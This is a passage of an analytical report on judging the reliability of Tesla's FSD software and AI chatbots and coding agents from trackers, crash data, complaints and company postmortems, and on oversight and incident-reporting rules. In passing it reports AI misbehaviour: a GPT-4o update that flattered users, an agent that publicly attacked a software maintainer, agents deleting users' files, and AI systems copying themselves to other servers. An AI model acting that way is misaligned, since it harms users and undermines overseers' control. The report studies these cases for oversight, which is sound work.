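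But the figures for version 14.2 imply an average drive of about 18 miles, so someone on the free trial could pass the 50-mile filter in three drives. The filter can't separate the two groups that matter, ordinary owners and the enthusiasts who got version 14.1 early.

Comparing each driver's results on both versions handles this problem better, because a nervous driver is probably nervous on both. Roth found records for 387 testers and compared the 17 who had usable figures for both version 13 and version 14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. A fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 17 tosses about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement.

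It is no evidence at all about the collapse, which happened between 14.1 and 14.2. Roth's comparison put both into a single version 14.

The choice of testers is another problem. According to Roth, the 17 are those who had at least one critical disengagement on each version. The comparison therefore leaves out anyone whose critical disengagements stopped or started with version 14, which would be the two clearest changes it could find.

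Even this account of the 17 may be wrong. Roth took a missing value to mean that a tester had no critical disengagements, so every tester with a usable value should have had at least one. But Roth also reports that the median version 14 tester with a usable value had 100% of drives free of critical disengagements, which is hard to explain under that reading. Roth's finding that 76% of version 14 records contain no critical disengagement depends on the same reading.

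A fairer test would take everyone who drove on both 14.1 and 14.2, including those who never had a critical disengagement. If they drove $m_1$ miles on the old version and $m_2$ on the new one, and nothing changed, each event has the same chance of falling on the new version:

$$P(\text{new version})=\frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}$$

Suppose each tester drives as far on version 14.1 as on 14.2, and together they record three events on 14.1 and twelve on 14.2. If the failure rate were the same on both versions, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 3.5% of the time. Testers without events still count, because their miles are part of the total.

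### The build that did get worse

In the same data, disengagements of any kind are much more common than critical ones, so they give an earlier warning. The share of drives with at least one disengagement rose from 16.9% on version 14.2 to 35.5% on 14.3, while the share with a critical one stayed at about 1%. Roth traces the rise to build 14.3.2, in which Tesla rewrote the compiler, the program that prepares the software to run on the car's computer. Users of that build complained of navigation failures and braking for no reason.

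Roth also mentions that 14.3.2 introduced structured logging of the reasons for disengagements, which might have led drivers to record more disengagements. But the figures recovered in the next build, 14.3.3, which counts against this explanation if the new logging stayed in place. A fault in 14.3.2 is the more likely cause, so Roth's conclusion that no regression contributed to the collapse is too generous to the software.

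Versions 14.2 and 14.3 still look far better than version 13. Miles per critical disengagement rose about fourfold, both overall and in cities, though Roth puts the gain at five- to eightfold.

### A takeover also depends on the driver

A driver who takes over never finds out what the car would have done. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users about why they took over. Many expected the software to fail. Others were embarrassed by how the car was driving, had an uncomfortable passenger, or didn't trust the car on unfamiliar roads. Some used new releases briefly to test the software's limits.

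The tracker's definitions should keep mere embarrassment out of the critical count, but the driver decides what was unsafe. Let $h$ be the number of dangerous situations the software creates per mile, $c$ the share in which the driver takes over and logs it as critical, and $u$ the number of unnecessary takeovers per mile that the driver logs as critical. Then

$$\text{logged rate}=hc+u$$

Suppose the software creates ten dangerous situations in 20,000 miles. A wary driver catches all ten and logs ten false alarms, for a rate of one critical disengagement per 1,000 miles. A relaxed driver catches eight and logs two false alarms, for a rate of one per 2,000 miles, so the software appears twice as good even though this driver missed two dangerous situations.

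This probably matters more as the software improves. An Electrek reviewer who often went hundreds of miles on version 14 without intervening admitted to becoming complacent. If other testers also relaxed, the tracker's figure would rise faster than the software's safety. Volunteers could check for this by saving video of their drives and having people who don't know which version was driving judge a random sample, including stretches without interventions.

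### What Tesla reports about itself

Tesla records far more driving than the volunteers do. *Article 39*, its safety case for approval in Europe, covers nearly two billion FSD miles in 2025 alone. Tesla's samples are therefore rarely too small, and the bigger problems are what it counts and what it compares.

In August 2026, Tesla said that FSD could go more than 25,000 miles between interventions, according to *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor. That is about 14 times the tracker's figure for miles between critical disengagements on version 14.3. If Tesla counts any disengagement as an intervention, its figure is more than 500 times the tracker's, which implies at most 50 miles between disengagements of any kind on 14.3. The numbers can't be compared until Tesla defines "intervention".

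Tesla also publishes crash rates, and in November 2025 it claimed that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. Koopman objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is over 12 years old and lacks safety features that every new car has. A better comparison, also from Tesla's figures, is with Teslas that people drove by hand with features such as automatic emergency braking. Those cars went about 5 million miles between major collisions, against 8.9 million with FSD, which reduces FSD's advantage to 1.8 times.

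Koopman expects even this figure to be too high. Tesla detects major collisions through signals from the car, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the software was active in the last five seconds before it, whereas federal rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from a failing system and crashes six seconds later, Tesla does not count the crash against FSD.

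The separate "US average" figures for highways and other roads also have a weakness, because they partly reflect how Tesla owners drive. Tesla says federal data don't divide crashes between the two road types in a comparable way, so it divided the national rate using the proportions from its own manually driven cars.

Road type can greatly affect comparisons between FSD and manual driving. Tesla's European evidence shows that in 2025, North American drivers did 63% of their FSD miles on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in similar cars. Koopman quotes Tesla's baseline as one major collision per 1.5 million highway miles and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. If FSD and manual driving both had those rates, FSD would still appear 17% safer overall because a larger share of its miles were on highways.

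In its European evidence, Tesla avoids that error by comparing cars on the same type of road. On small local roads, cars using FSD had 40% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and on main roads they had 69% fewer. But Tesla says it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, any of which may affect when people switch FSD on. It calls these results observational associations, though on its US page it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

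Selection might explain the 40% difference if drivers tend to take over on local roads when it is dark or busy. It would have to be very strong to explain the 69%. Either way, the crash rate is for FSD with a person ready to intervene. Roth divides Tesla's miles per major crash by the tracker's miles per critical disengagement and gets about 2,700 critical disengagements per crash. Nobody knows how many of those disengagements would have ended in a crash without the driver.

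### What federal crash reports add

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to report some crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. For driver-assistance systems like FSD, they must report such a crash only if someone was killed or sent to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was hit. The threshold is lower for driverless systems and includes some crashes that only damage property.

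*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 driver-assistance crashes that Tesla reported for July 2026, up from 135 in March. The count combines FSD and the simpler Autopilot, and use of both may have grown. Lambert says in a companion article, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026), that Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's reports, but accepts that its cars probably drive the most miles with driver assistance on. Tesla may also report a larger share of its cars' crashes. NHTSA warns that companies with less advanced data links often learn of a crash only if the owner tells them.

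The rules let companies ask to keep parts of their crash reports confidential. Tesla withholds the description of the crash, the software version and whether the system was meant for that road, so an observer can't use the reports to learn whether version 14.3.2 crashed more than 14.3.3. Lambert recovered some of the missing detail by matching the time, city and car model with local news. The matches showed that driver assistance was on during four fatal crashes in July, which the public hadn't known, but not that the software caused them.

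Waymo publishes the mileage of its driverless taxis, which makes it possible to calculate a crash rate. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurers' research institute IIHS, reports 64 crashes that would normally be reported to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people driving in the same places from 2021 to 2024, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. With 64 crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.6, still far below the human rate.

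Results for individual cities are less certain. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this figure covers only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one more or one fewer would change the result by nearly half. The study also excluded freeways, which Waymo didn't use at the time.

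The figure of 64 depended heavily on judgement, because most federal reports on driverless systems describe minor incidents that people wouldn't report to the police. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged that only 22% were serious enough to report to the police, according to Carrier Management (2026). The full study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

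*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 24 crashes involving Tesla's driverless taxis in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, or about 12 per million. The human rate is 4.06 per million, but it uses a different threshold for counting crashes. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to involve the police, there were about five, or 2.5 per million miles. The 95% interval for five events runs from 0.8 to 5.8 per million, which includes both Waymo's rate and the human one.

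The 22% figure may not apply to Tesla, either. It comes from other companies' data before June 2025, when NHTSA set a minimum level of property damage for reporting minor driverless crashes. So the evidence doesn't establish that the taxis are less safe than human drivers, as the title claims, or that they are safer.

The software did not cause some of those crashes. Motorhead found five Tesla taxi crashes in which a remote human operator was driving, three of them after the company removed its onboard safety monitors in January. Tesla had reported the automated system as engaged in all five.

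*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, much as the proportional reporting ratio does with complaints. Jang used a language model to sort crash descriptions by type, then compared the 2021–2024 cases with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 19–56% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers, the two were equally common.

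Jang also found traps in the records:

- Waymo writes "None" in the driver field for a driverless trip, while its former rival Cruise wrote that the operator was remote. Searching for "None" in those years finds 455 Waymo crashes and one from anyone else.
- Companies tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even if the damage is slight. Counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash makes reversing accidents look ten times too common among driverless cars. They disappear from the serious category if only tows of the other vehicle count.
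- Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. This accounts for about 42% of the gap in how often their crashes cause injury.

The companies' wording also matters. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model identified only seven of these from the companies' descriptions.

### Matching the source to the question

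| Question | Most useful source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do drivers take over more on a new version? | The tracker, comparing the same drivers on both | Their caution and routes may change as well |
| How often does supervised driving end in a major crash? | Tesla's rates by type of road | Drivers choose when to use FSD, and some crashes go uncounted |
| Do driverless cars crash less often than people? | Federal reports combined with published mileage | Someone must first make the crash thresholds match |
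| Do driverless cars have different kinds of crash? | Federal reports alone | Companies write the descriptions |
| Was driver assistance on in a particular crash? | Federal reports matched with local news | Being on doesn't make it the cause |

None of these sources covers dangerous driving by a car with no driver to take over when no crash results. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's taxis for speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists three video links as evidence and no crashes. The videos could show that the taxis speed in these zones, but not how often. Passengers could measure that by agreeing to log the car's speed on every ride through such a zone, including rides on which it slowed down. If it never sped in 60 rides, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the speeding rate at about one ride in 20.

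## Telling whether a service has got worse

Tesla owners know which software build their car is running, but people who use a chatbot or coding assistant often see only a product name. From time to time, many of these users complain that the service has got worse. In several cases the operator later found a cause and published it, so we can compare the complaints with what had changed.

### ChatGPT and the prime numbers

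By mid-2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4's March and June versions, which OpenAI still offered to developers. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 became far worse at saying whether a number was prime. But all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They thought neither version was checking for factors.

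Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would give. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of these have a factor below 30, so the March version could get many right from the last digit alone, which shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5.

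The June version had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a much smaller fall. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. They accept that this distinction does little to help someone whose prompts have stopped working. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same questions. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

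### Claude's three faults in 2025

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three faults in the systems that serve the model.

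The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. According to the postmortem, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made the fault much worse, and it peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes left the most likely next token out of the model's choices.

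Anthropic's tests missed the three faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores hardly moved. The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so customers could give conflicting but accurate accounts of Claude's quality. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change.

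Complaints prompted the investigation, and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed reports from users with helping to isolate the faults. It is less clear that the earliest complainers were right, because so few requests were affected in early August that many of their complaints could have been the kind users make even when nothing has changed. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found Anthropic's first admission notable because such complaints are often unfounded.

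### The update that early users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update reached everyone on a Friday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on Monday.

OpenAI's own tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it launched the update despite their doubts. It had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The training had also used users' thumbs-up ratings, which probably made the problem worse. People may enjoy a flattering answer when they rate it and still object after a weekend of such answers, so an observer shouldn't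 treat ratings and complaints as the same evidence.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

A year later, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the software around its models, as described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, to speed up responses. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasons for its actions. On 16 April the company told the model to write at most 25 words between actions, which hurt its coding when combined with other prompt changes. By 20 April Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three.

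Anthropic began looking into reports of problems in early March, but neither its tests nor its staff's use reproduced them at first. Two unrelated internal experiments helped hide the memory bug. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's responses.

Stella Laurenzo, who runs AI infrastructure at the chip maker AMD, had better evidence than most, from an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions that Rentier Digital describes. Between January and March, the median length of recorded reasoning fell from 2,200 characters to 600, and the number of files the agent read before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. A member of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that Anthropic had started hiding the model's reasoning from the display without reducing it. That might explain some of the shorter reasoning, but not why the agent read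 fewer files.

The January baseline is a bigger problem because the January and March sessions probably ran on different models. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6, in February. Laurenzo's logs are good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed, but an observer can't tell from them how much of the change was due to the March setting.

### When the operator finds little or nothing

In August 2024, a popular Reddit post claimed that Claude had been "dumbed down", and many users agreed (The Decoder, *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*). In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Anthropic replied that an initial investigation showed no widespread issues and that it had changed neither the model nor the systems serving it, but outsiders had no way to check this.

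In October 2025, OpenAI looked into similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. The team found slightly worse results on some older hardware, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also begun connecting Codex to more outside tools, and more of their sessions ran so long that the model had to work from summaries of the earlier conversation, which made it less accurate.

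According to Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security change introduced a fault that shipped on 1 October and was still there when the investigation ended. The investigators had tested every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first faulty one, without reporting the fault. Fitch reported its cause and a way to reproduce it the following January.

Users can also perceive changes that never happened. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, the developer of another AI product describes announcing improvements that had not gone live and users immediately praising the return of the "missing" performance. The episode resembles a placebo test, though the account is one person's recollection.

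A one-off reader poll is weak evidence that a service has got worse. Walker (2026) reports in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* that over 60% of more than 1,200 voters thought Gemini had got worse in recent months. The voters chose to take part, and the website had already covered claims that Gemini was getting "dumber", which could have encouraged complaints. There is also nothing to compare the 60% with. If the site asked the same question every month about several assistants, a jump for one of them would be stronger evidence of a decline.

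We can't use these cases to estimate how often a wave of complaints has a real cause, because companies have more reason to publish a long account when they find one.

### How many test runs it takes

Outsiders can give a service the same tasks on a schedule instead of relying on complaints. *ChatLog* (2023), an early example, tested ChatGPT daily and monthly. But small declines take many runs to detect.

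Suppose a service completes a share $p_1$ of tasks before a change and $p_2$ after it. The number of runs needed in each period is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a fall from 80% to 77%,

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.160+0.177)}{0.03^2}\approx 2{,}900$$

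The tester needs about 2,900 runs before the change and another 2,900 after. A fall to 70% needs only about 290 in each period, because the required number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

Repeating a fixed set of tasks can reduce the number of runs needed. If the service always passes 60% of the tasks and passes each of the others half the time, only the second group adds noise, and about 1,700 runs in each period are enough. The result applies only to those tasks, which may not resemble what users do.

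A fault that affects few requests is much harder to detect. Suppose that misrouting cuts the success rate on affected requests from 80% to 40%. If it affects 16% of requests, the overall rate falls to 73.6%, and a tester would need about 680 runs in each period to detect the drop. If it affects 0.8%, the overall rate falls only to 79.7%, and the tester would need nearly 250,000 runs in each period. These figures assume that each run is equally likely to be misrouted. If a service keeps sending one account to the same server, a tester with one account learns less from each run and should spread the runs over several accounts.

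The table shows the same arithmetic for the Claude Code changes, assuming a tracker that runs 50 tasks a day, has a well-established 80% baseline, and happens to compare exactly the right dates.

| Change | Days in effect | Test runs | Smallest fall with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | 34 | 1,700 | 2.8 points |
| Repeated clearing of reasoning | 15 | 750 | 4.2 points |
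| Limit on words | 4 | 200 | 8.2 points |

When Anthropic tested the word limit afterwards, one of its evaluations showed a 3% drop. With 200 runs, the tracker would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting a three-point drop.

The memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so more runs wouldn't have revealed it if each task ran without a break.

### False alarms from checking every day

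A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will report a drop on about 18 days a year even if the service doesn't change. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%. If people on a forum discuss the tracker only when it shows a drop, readers there will see mostly bad news.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends methods that limit false alarms while keeping the delay before detection short. A standard one, the cumulative sum, adds up small shortfalls from day to day. With a baseline of 80% and a day's score of $x_t$ percent,

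$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+(80-x_t)-1.5\big)$$

If nothing has changed, subtracting 1.5 each day tends to bring the sum back towards zero. If the true success rate falls to 77%, the sum grows by about 1.5 points a day on average. A tracker with 50 runs a day that raises an alarm when the sum passes 36 will give about one false alarm a year and detect that fall after about three weeks on average. With a lower limit, it would detect the fall sooner but give more false alarms.

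### What today's trackers can show

MarginLab's public tracker tests Claude Code daily on programming problems from SWE-Bench-Pro. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the project. Early in 2026 the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month, which started the Hacker News discussion.

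In that thread, a co-author of the original SWE-bench noted that MarginLab seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day. Its daily threshold was 14 points, about the margin of error for 50 tasks when the success rate is near 50%. A month gives about 1,500 runs, and the difference between two such months has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so a four-point drop only just exceeds it. The co-author suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would collect 2,900 runs in one or two days. Averaging runs from different times of day should also reduce the effect of overloaded servers, which the co-author said might lower scores.

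MarginLab always tests the newest release of Claude Code with the best available model. This suits someone deciding whether to use the product today, but a change in scores could come from one or more of a new model, new software and changed default settings. It would help separate these causes to also test an older release of Claude Code, and to test the model with fixed settings through Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Anthropic says the 2026 changes didn't affect the API, so scores there should have stayed level while Claude Code's fell.

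A falling score may not mean the product has got worse. One commenter suggested that Anthropic might have tuned Claude Code too closely to the benchmark at first and then adjusted it for real work.

Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots daily success rates with 90% intervals. Even if those intervals are correct, about nine or ten of the 95 should miss the true rate. The chart also puts consecutive days' scores side by side, which draws attention to the differences most likely to be noise.

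Other trackers look for any change in a model, much like the tests that check whether a reseller is offering the genuine one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) asked 189 services every hour for the probabilities a model gave to a single token. At the usual 5% significance level, hourly checks over four months would have raised about 27,000 false alarms, so the researchers looked for results that stood out from each service's recent variation. They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details, and one of the two, Nebius AI, added that it regularly made changes.

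This method is cheap and sensitive, but it only works on services that disclose token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the service's answers. Neither method shows whether a change made the service better or worse.

A fixed set of tasks removes one common source of confusion, which is that users' own work gets harder. Benenson started another tracker, Code Canary, because it was so hard to tell whether the model or the user's own hastily written code was at fault (*Introducing*, 2026). Suppose an agent completes 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. A programmer whose work is 80% easy tasks sees it succeed 80% of the time. If the project grows until half the tasks are hard, the rate falls to 65% even though the agent hasn't changed.

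### Turning a complaint into a test

Complaints can identify a problem that nobody thought to test for, and a specific symptom can be much easier to detect than a fall in the overall success rate. The Codex bug that made the model switch languages affected at most 0.25% of sessions. If every affected session failed, a success rate of 80% would drop by only 0.2 points, and detecting that would take about 630,000 runs before the bug appeared and as many after. But if such switches normally never happen, a tester who knows to look for them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 1,200 sessions at that rate.

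A tester can also recreate the conditions that users describe. If users say that Claude Code becomes forgetful after a break, the tester can run the same tasks with and without an hour's pause in the middle, on both the current release and an older one. If the pause cuts the success rate on the current release from 80% to 50%, about 36 runs with the pause and 36 without would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A tester with a few accounts could finish those runs in a day or two, whereas Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of its memory bug.

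## What outside tracking can support in oversight

Outside observers can use public evidence to show that a behaviour occurs, raise an alarm, compare systems or periods, or help prove that a company broke a rule. How much evidence someone needs to act on a reproduced fault depends on the decision. A programmer deciding whether to back up files needs much less than a regulator deciding whether to fine the company.

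| Use | Attribution needed | Denominator needed | Verification needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a behaviour occurs | The product, and the version if the claim is about a version | None | One well-documented case, ideally with the original log |
| Raising an alarm | The product | None, though the usual number of reports helps | Signs that the reports are plausible and describe separate events |
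| Ranking systems or tracking a trend | The version behind every event counted | Comparable use of each system, or in each period | Known error rates, and evidence that people report equally readily |
| Proving a breach | The exact system and the company responsible for it | None, unless the rule sets a rate | Original records, the cause, and the operator's reply |

A single case can be enough to make a company change its product. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that attention on X to the Replit incident forced the company to update its agent, even though outsiders didn't know how common such failures were.

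An alarm can rest on weaker evidence, because acting on it may cost little. Let $p$ be the chance that the fault is real, $B$ the amount saved by acting if it is, and $K$ the cost of acting if it isn't. On average, acting pays when

$$pB>(1-p)K \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{K}{B+K}$$

Suppose that investigating complaints costs an operator 5,000 dollars in staff time, and that catching a real fault early saves users 500,000 dollars. The investigation is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 1%. If the operator would lose 2 million dollars by withdrawing a sound model, it should be at least 80% sure that the model is faulty before withdrawing it. An observer who thinks a fault is 10% likely should therefore ask for an investigation, but not a withdrawal.

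To prove a breach, a customer may not need to measure how often it happens. If a reseller promises one model and sends answers from another, one proven case is enough. But the customer must also show who was responsible, which is difficult when the reseller bought its access from someone else.

### How much access outsiders need

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which runs the Loss of Control Observatory, values public evidence for its speed and independence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that public posts can reveal an incident within minutes, while EU rules give companies between two and 15 days to report one. Observers can also collect posts without legal powers or an agreement with an AI company. However, the minutes are counted from when a user posts, and some users won't notice the problem for weeks.

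*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more modest conclusion, based on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and open-source investigation. It calls for more public monitoring, but only as a complement to other sources, because public monitoring alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Companies hold many of the most informative records, such as internal logs. Shaffer Shane advised on the study, so it isn't a rival group's criticism.

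Bollinger and colleagues also recommend watching for AI systems that make unexpected connections or copy themselves to other servers. They say this monitoring doesn't depend on AI companies' cooperation, but they rate it in a table as hard to do without a regulator's access to data.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's answers. With access to its weights and internal calculations, an auditor can search more efficiently for inputs that make it misbehave, or retrain it to see whether a harmful ability is only suppressed. The paper also argues that auditors should see training methods and the company's own test results. Such access would help most with questions about capability. An auditor trying to learn how many users lost files last month would get more from usage records than from the weights.

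Outsiders already find flaws in AI systems but risk a suspended account or legal threats for looking, according to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025). The paper proposes legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, a standard form for reporting flaws, and a way to send each report to every company whose model may share the flaw.

Aviation shows how much several reporting channels can capture together. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, compared with about 6% of adverse drug reactions in the review mentioned earlier. Most of the collision reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air-traffic staff supplied 7% of reports and added details to another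 7%. The paper also warns against using one system both to learn from failures and to punish them, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer information.

Companies have their own objections. In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice says that auditing and data-sharing rules could endanger trade secrets and private records. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that a lawsuit may also force a company to hand over a candid internal account of how its AI hurt someone, so the people who best understand a failure have a reason not to write it down. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, suggests that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That might make products safer, but outsiders would not learn about the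 incidents.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups told US senators in September that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. They want mandatory, independent audits.

The privacy objection is strongest against letting researchers browse everyone's conversations, which can contain medical details, passwords and employers' code. It is much weaker when a user has publicly reported a failure and agrees to let an auditor look up that one session.

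### What operators could disclose

Every answer could carry an identifier for the model and settings that produced it. One identifier per session would not be enough, because a service can switch models partway through, as in the case Tom's Hardware reported. A public log could give the time of each change, including those to system prompts, default settings and the routing of requests. Anthropic traced its published faults to changes like these. The log would not list faults the company hadn't found, but observers could see which change came just before a jump in complaints. To protect trade secrets, the company could log a change to the system prompt without publishing the prompt itself.

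An AI agent's posts and code could carry a label with the agent's name and a reference number that the platform can trace to its owner. One agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post, and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists its underlying model as unidentified. A label could have helped identify it. People who want to deceive would leave the label off, so a missing label would be only weak evidence that a human was responsible.

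Usage totals can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose observers verify 12 unwanted deletions by agent A and six by agent B, so A looks twice as bad. The companies then reveal that A had 6 million sessions in which it could delete files, and B had 1 million. The reported rates are two per million for A and six per million for B, so B now looks three times as bad, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 8 times. The difference could still disappear if B's users are more willing to post about deletions. A company that considers its totals sensitive could round them to two significant figures, which would barely widen the interval.

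The total should cover sessions with the relevant permissions, counted separately for each version. A total of all weekly users would be far less useful, because most of them may never give the AI access to files.

Outside researchers could examine a random sample of sessions on the company's own computers and take away only counts. They could then measure how often users fail to notice a problem, which can't be measured from complaints. The researchers should draw the sample themselves, because a company could otherwise choose sessions that make its product look good.

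**Matching reports to logs.** Suppose that 40 users who have publicly reported deletions let an auditor look up their sessions, and the auditor confirms 30 of the reports. Separately, the company's software searches all the logs and finds 600 unwanted deletions, which reviewers confirm. The search found 24 of the auditor's 30, or 80%. The true total is then about

$$\frac{600}{24/30}=750$$

Users publicly reported 30 of those 750, or 4%. With only 30 confirmed reports to test the search, the total could plausibly be from 660 to 960. The total may well be higher, because people tend to report dramatic deletions, and the software probably finds those more easily too. Still, a rough estimate of the reported share would improve every later count of complaints, as long as the auditor repeated the exercise often enough to notice when users' habits changed.

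### Who receives incident reports

Laws already require some AI companies to report serious incidents, but mostly to governments. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law | Status | Who receives reports | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No individual reports, which are confidential |
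| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | The state, through a new office in its Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from that office |

The EU's AI Act requires these developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national regulators.

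California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The California office that receives these reports must also accept reports from the public, so it could compare the two. But individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outside researchers can't make that comparison themselves.

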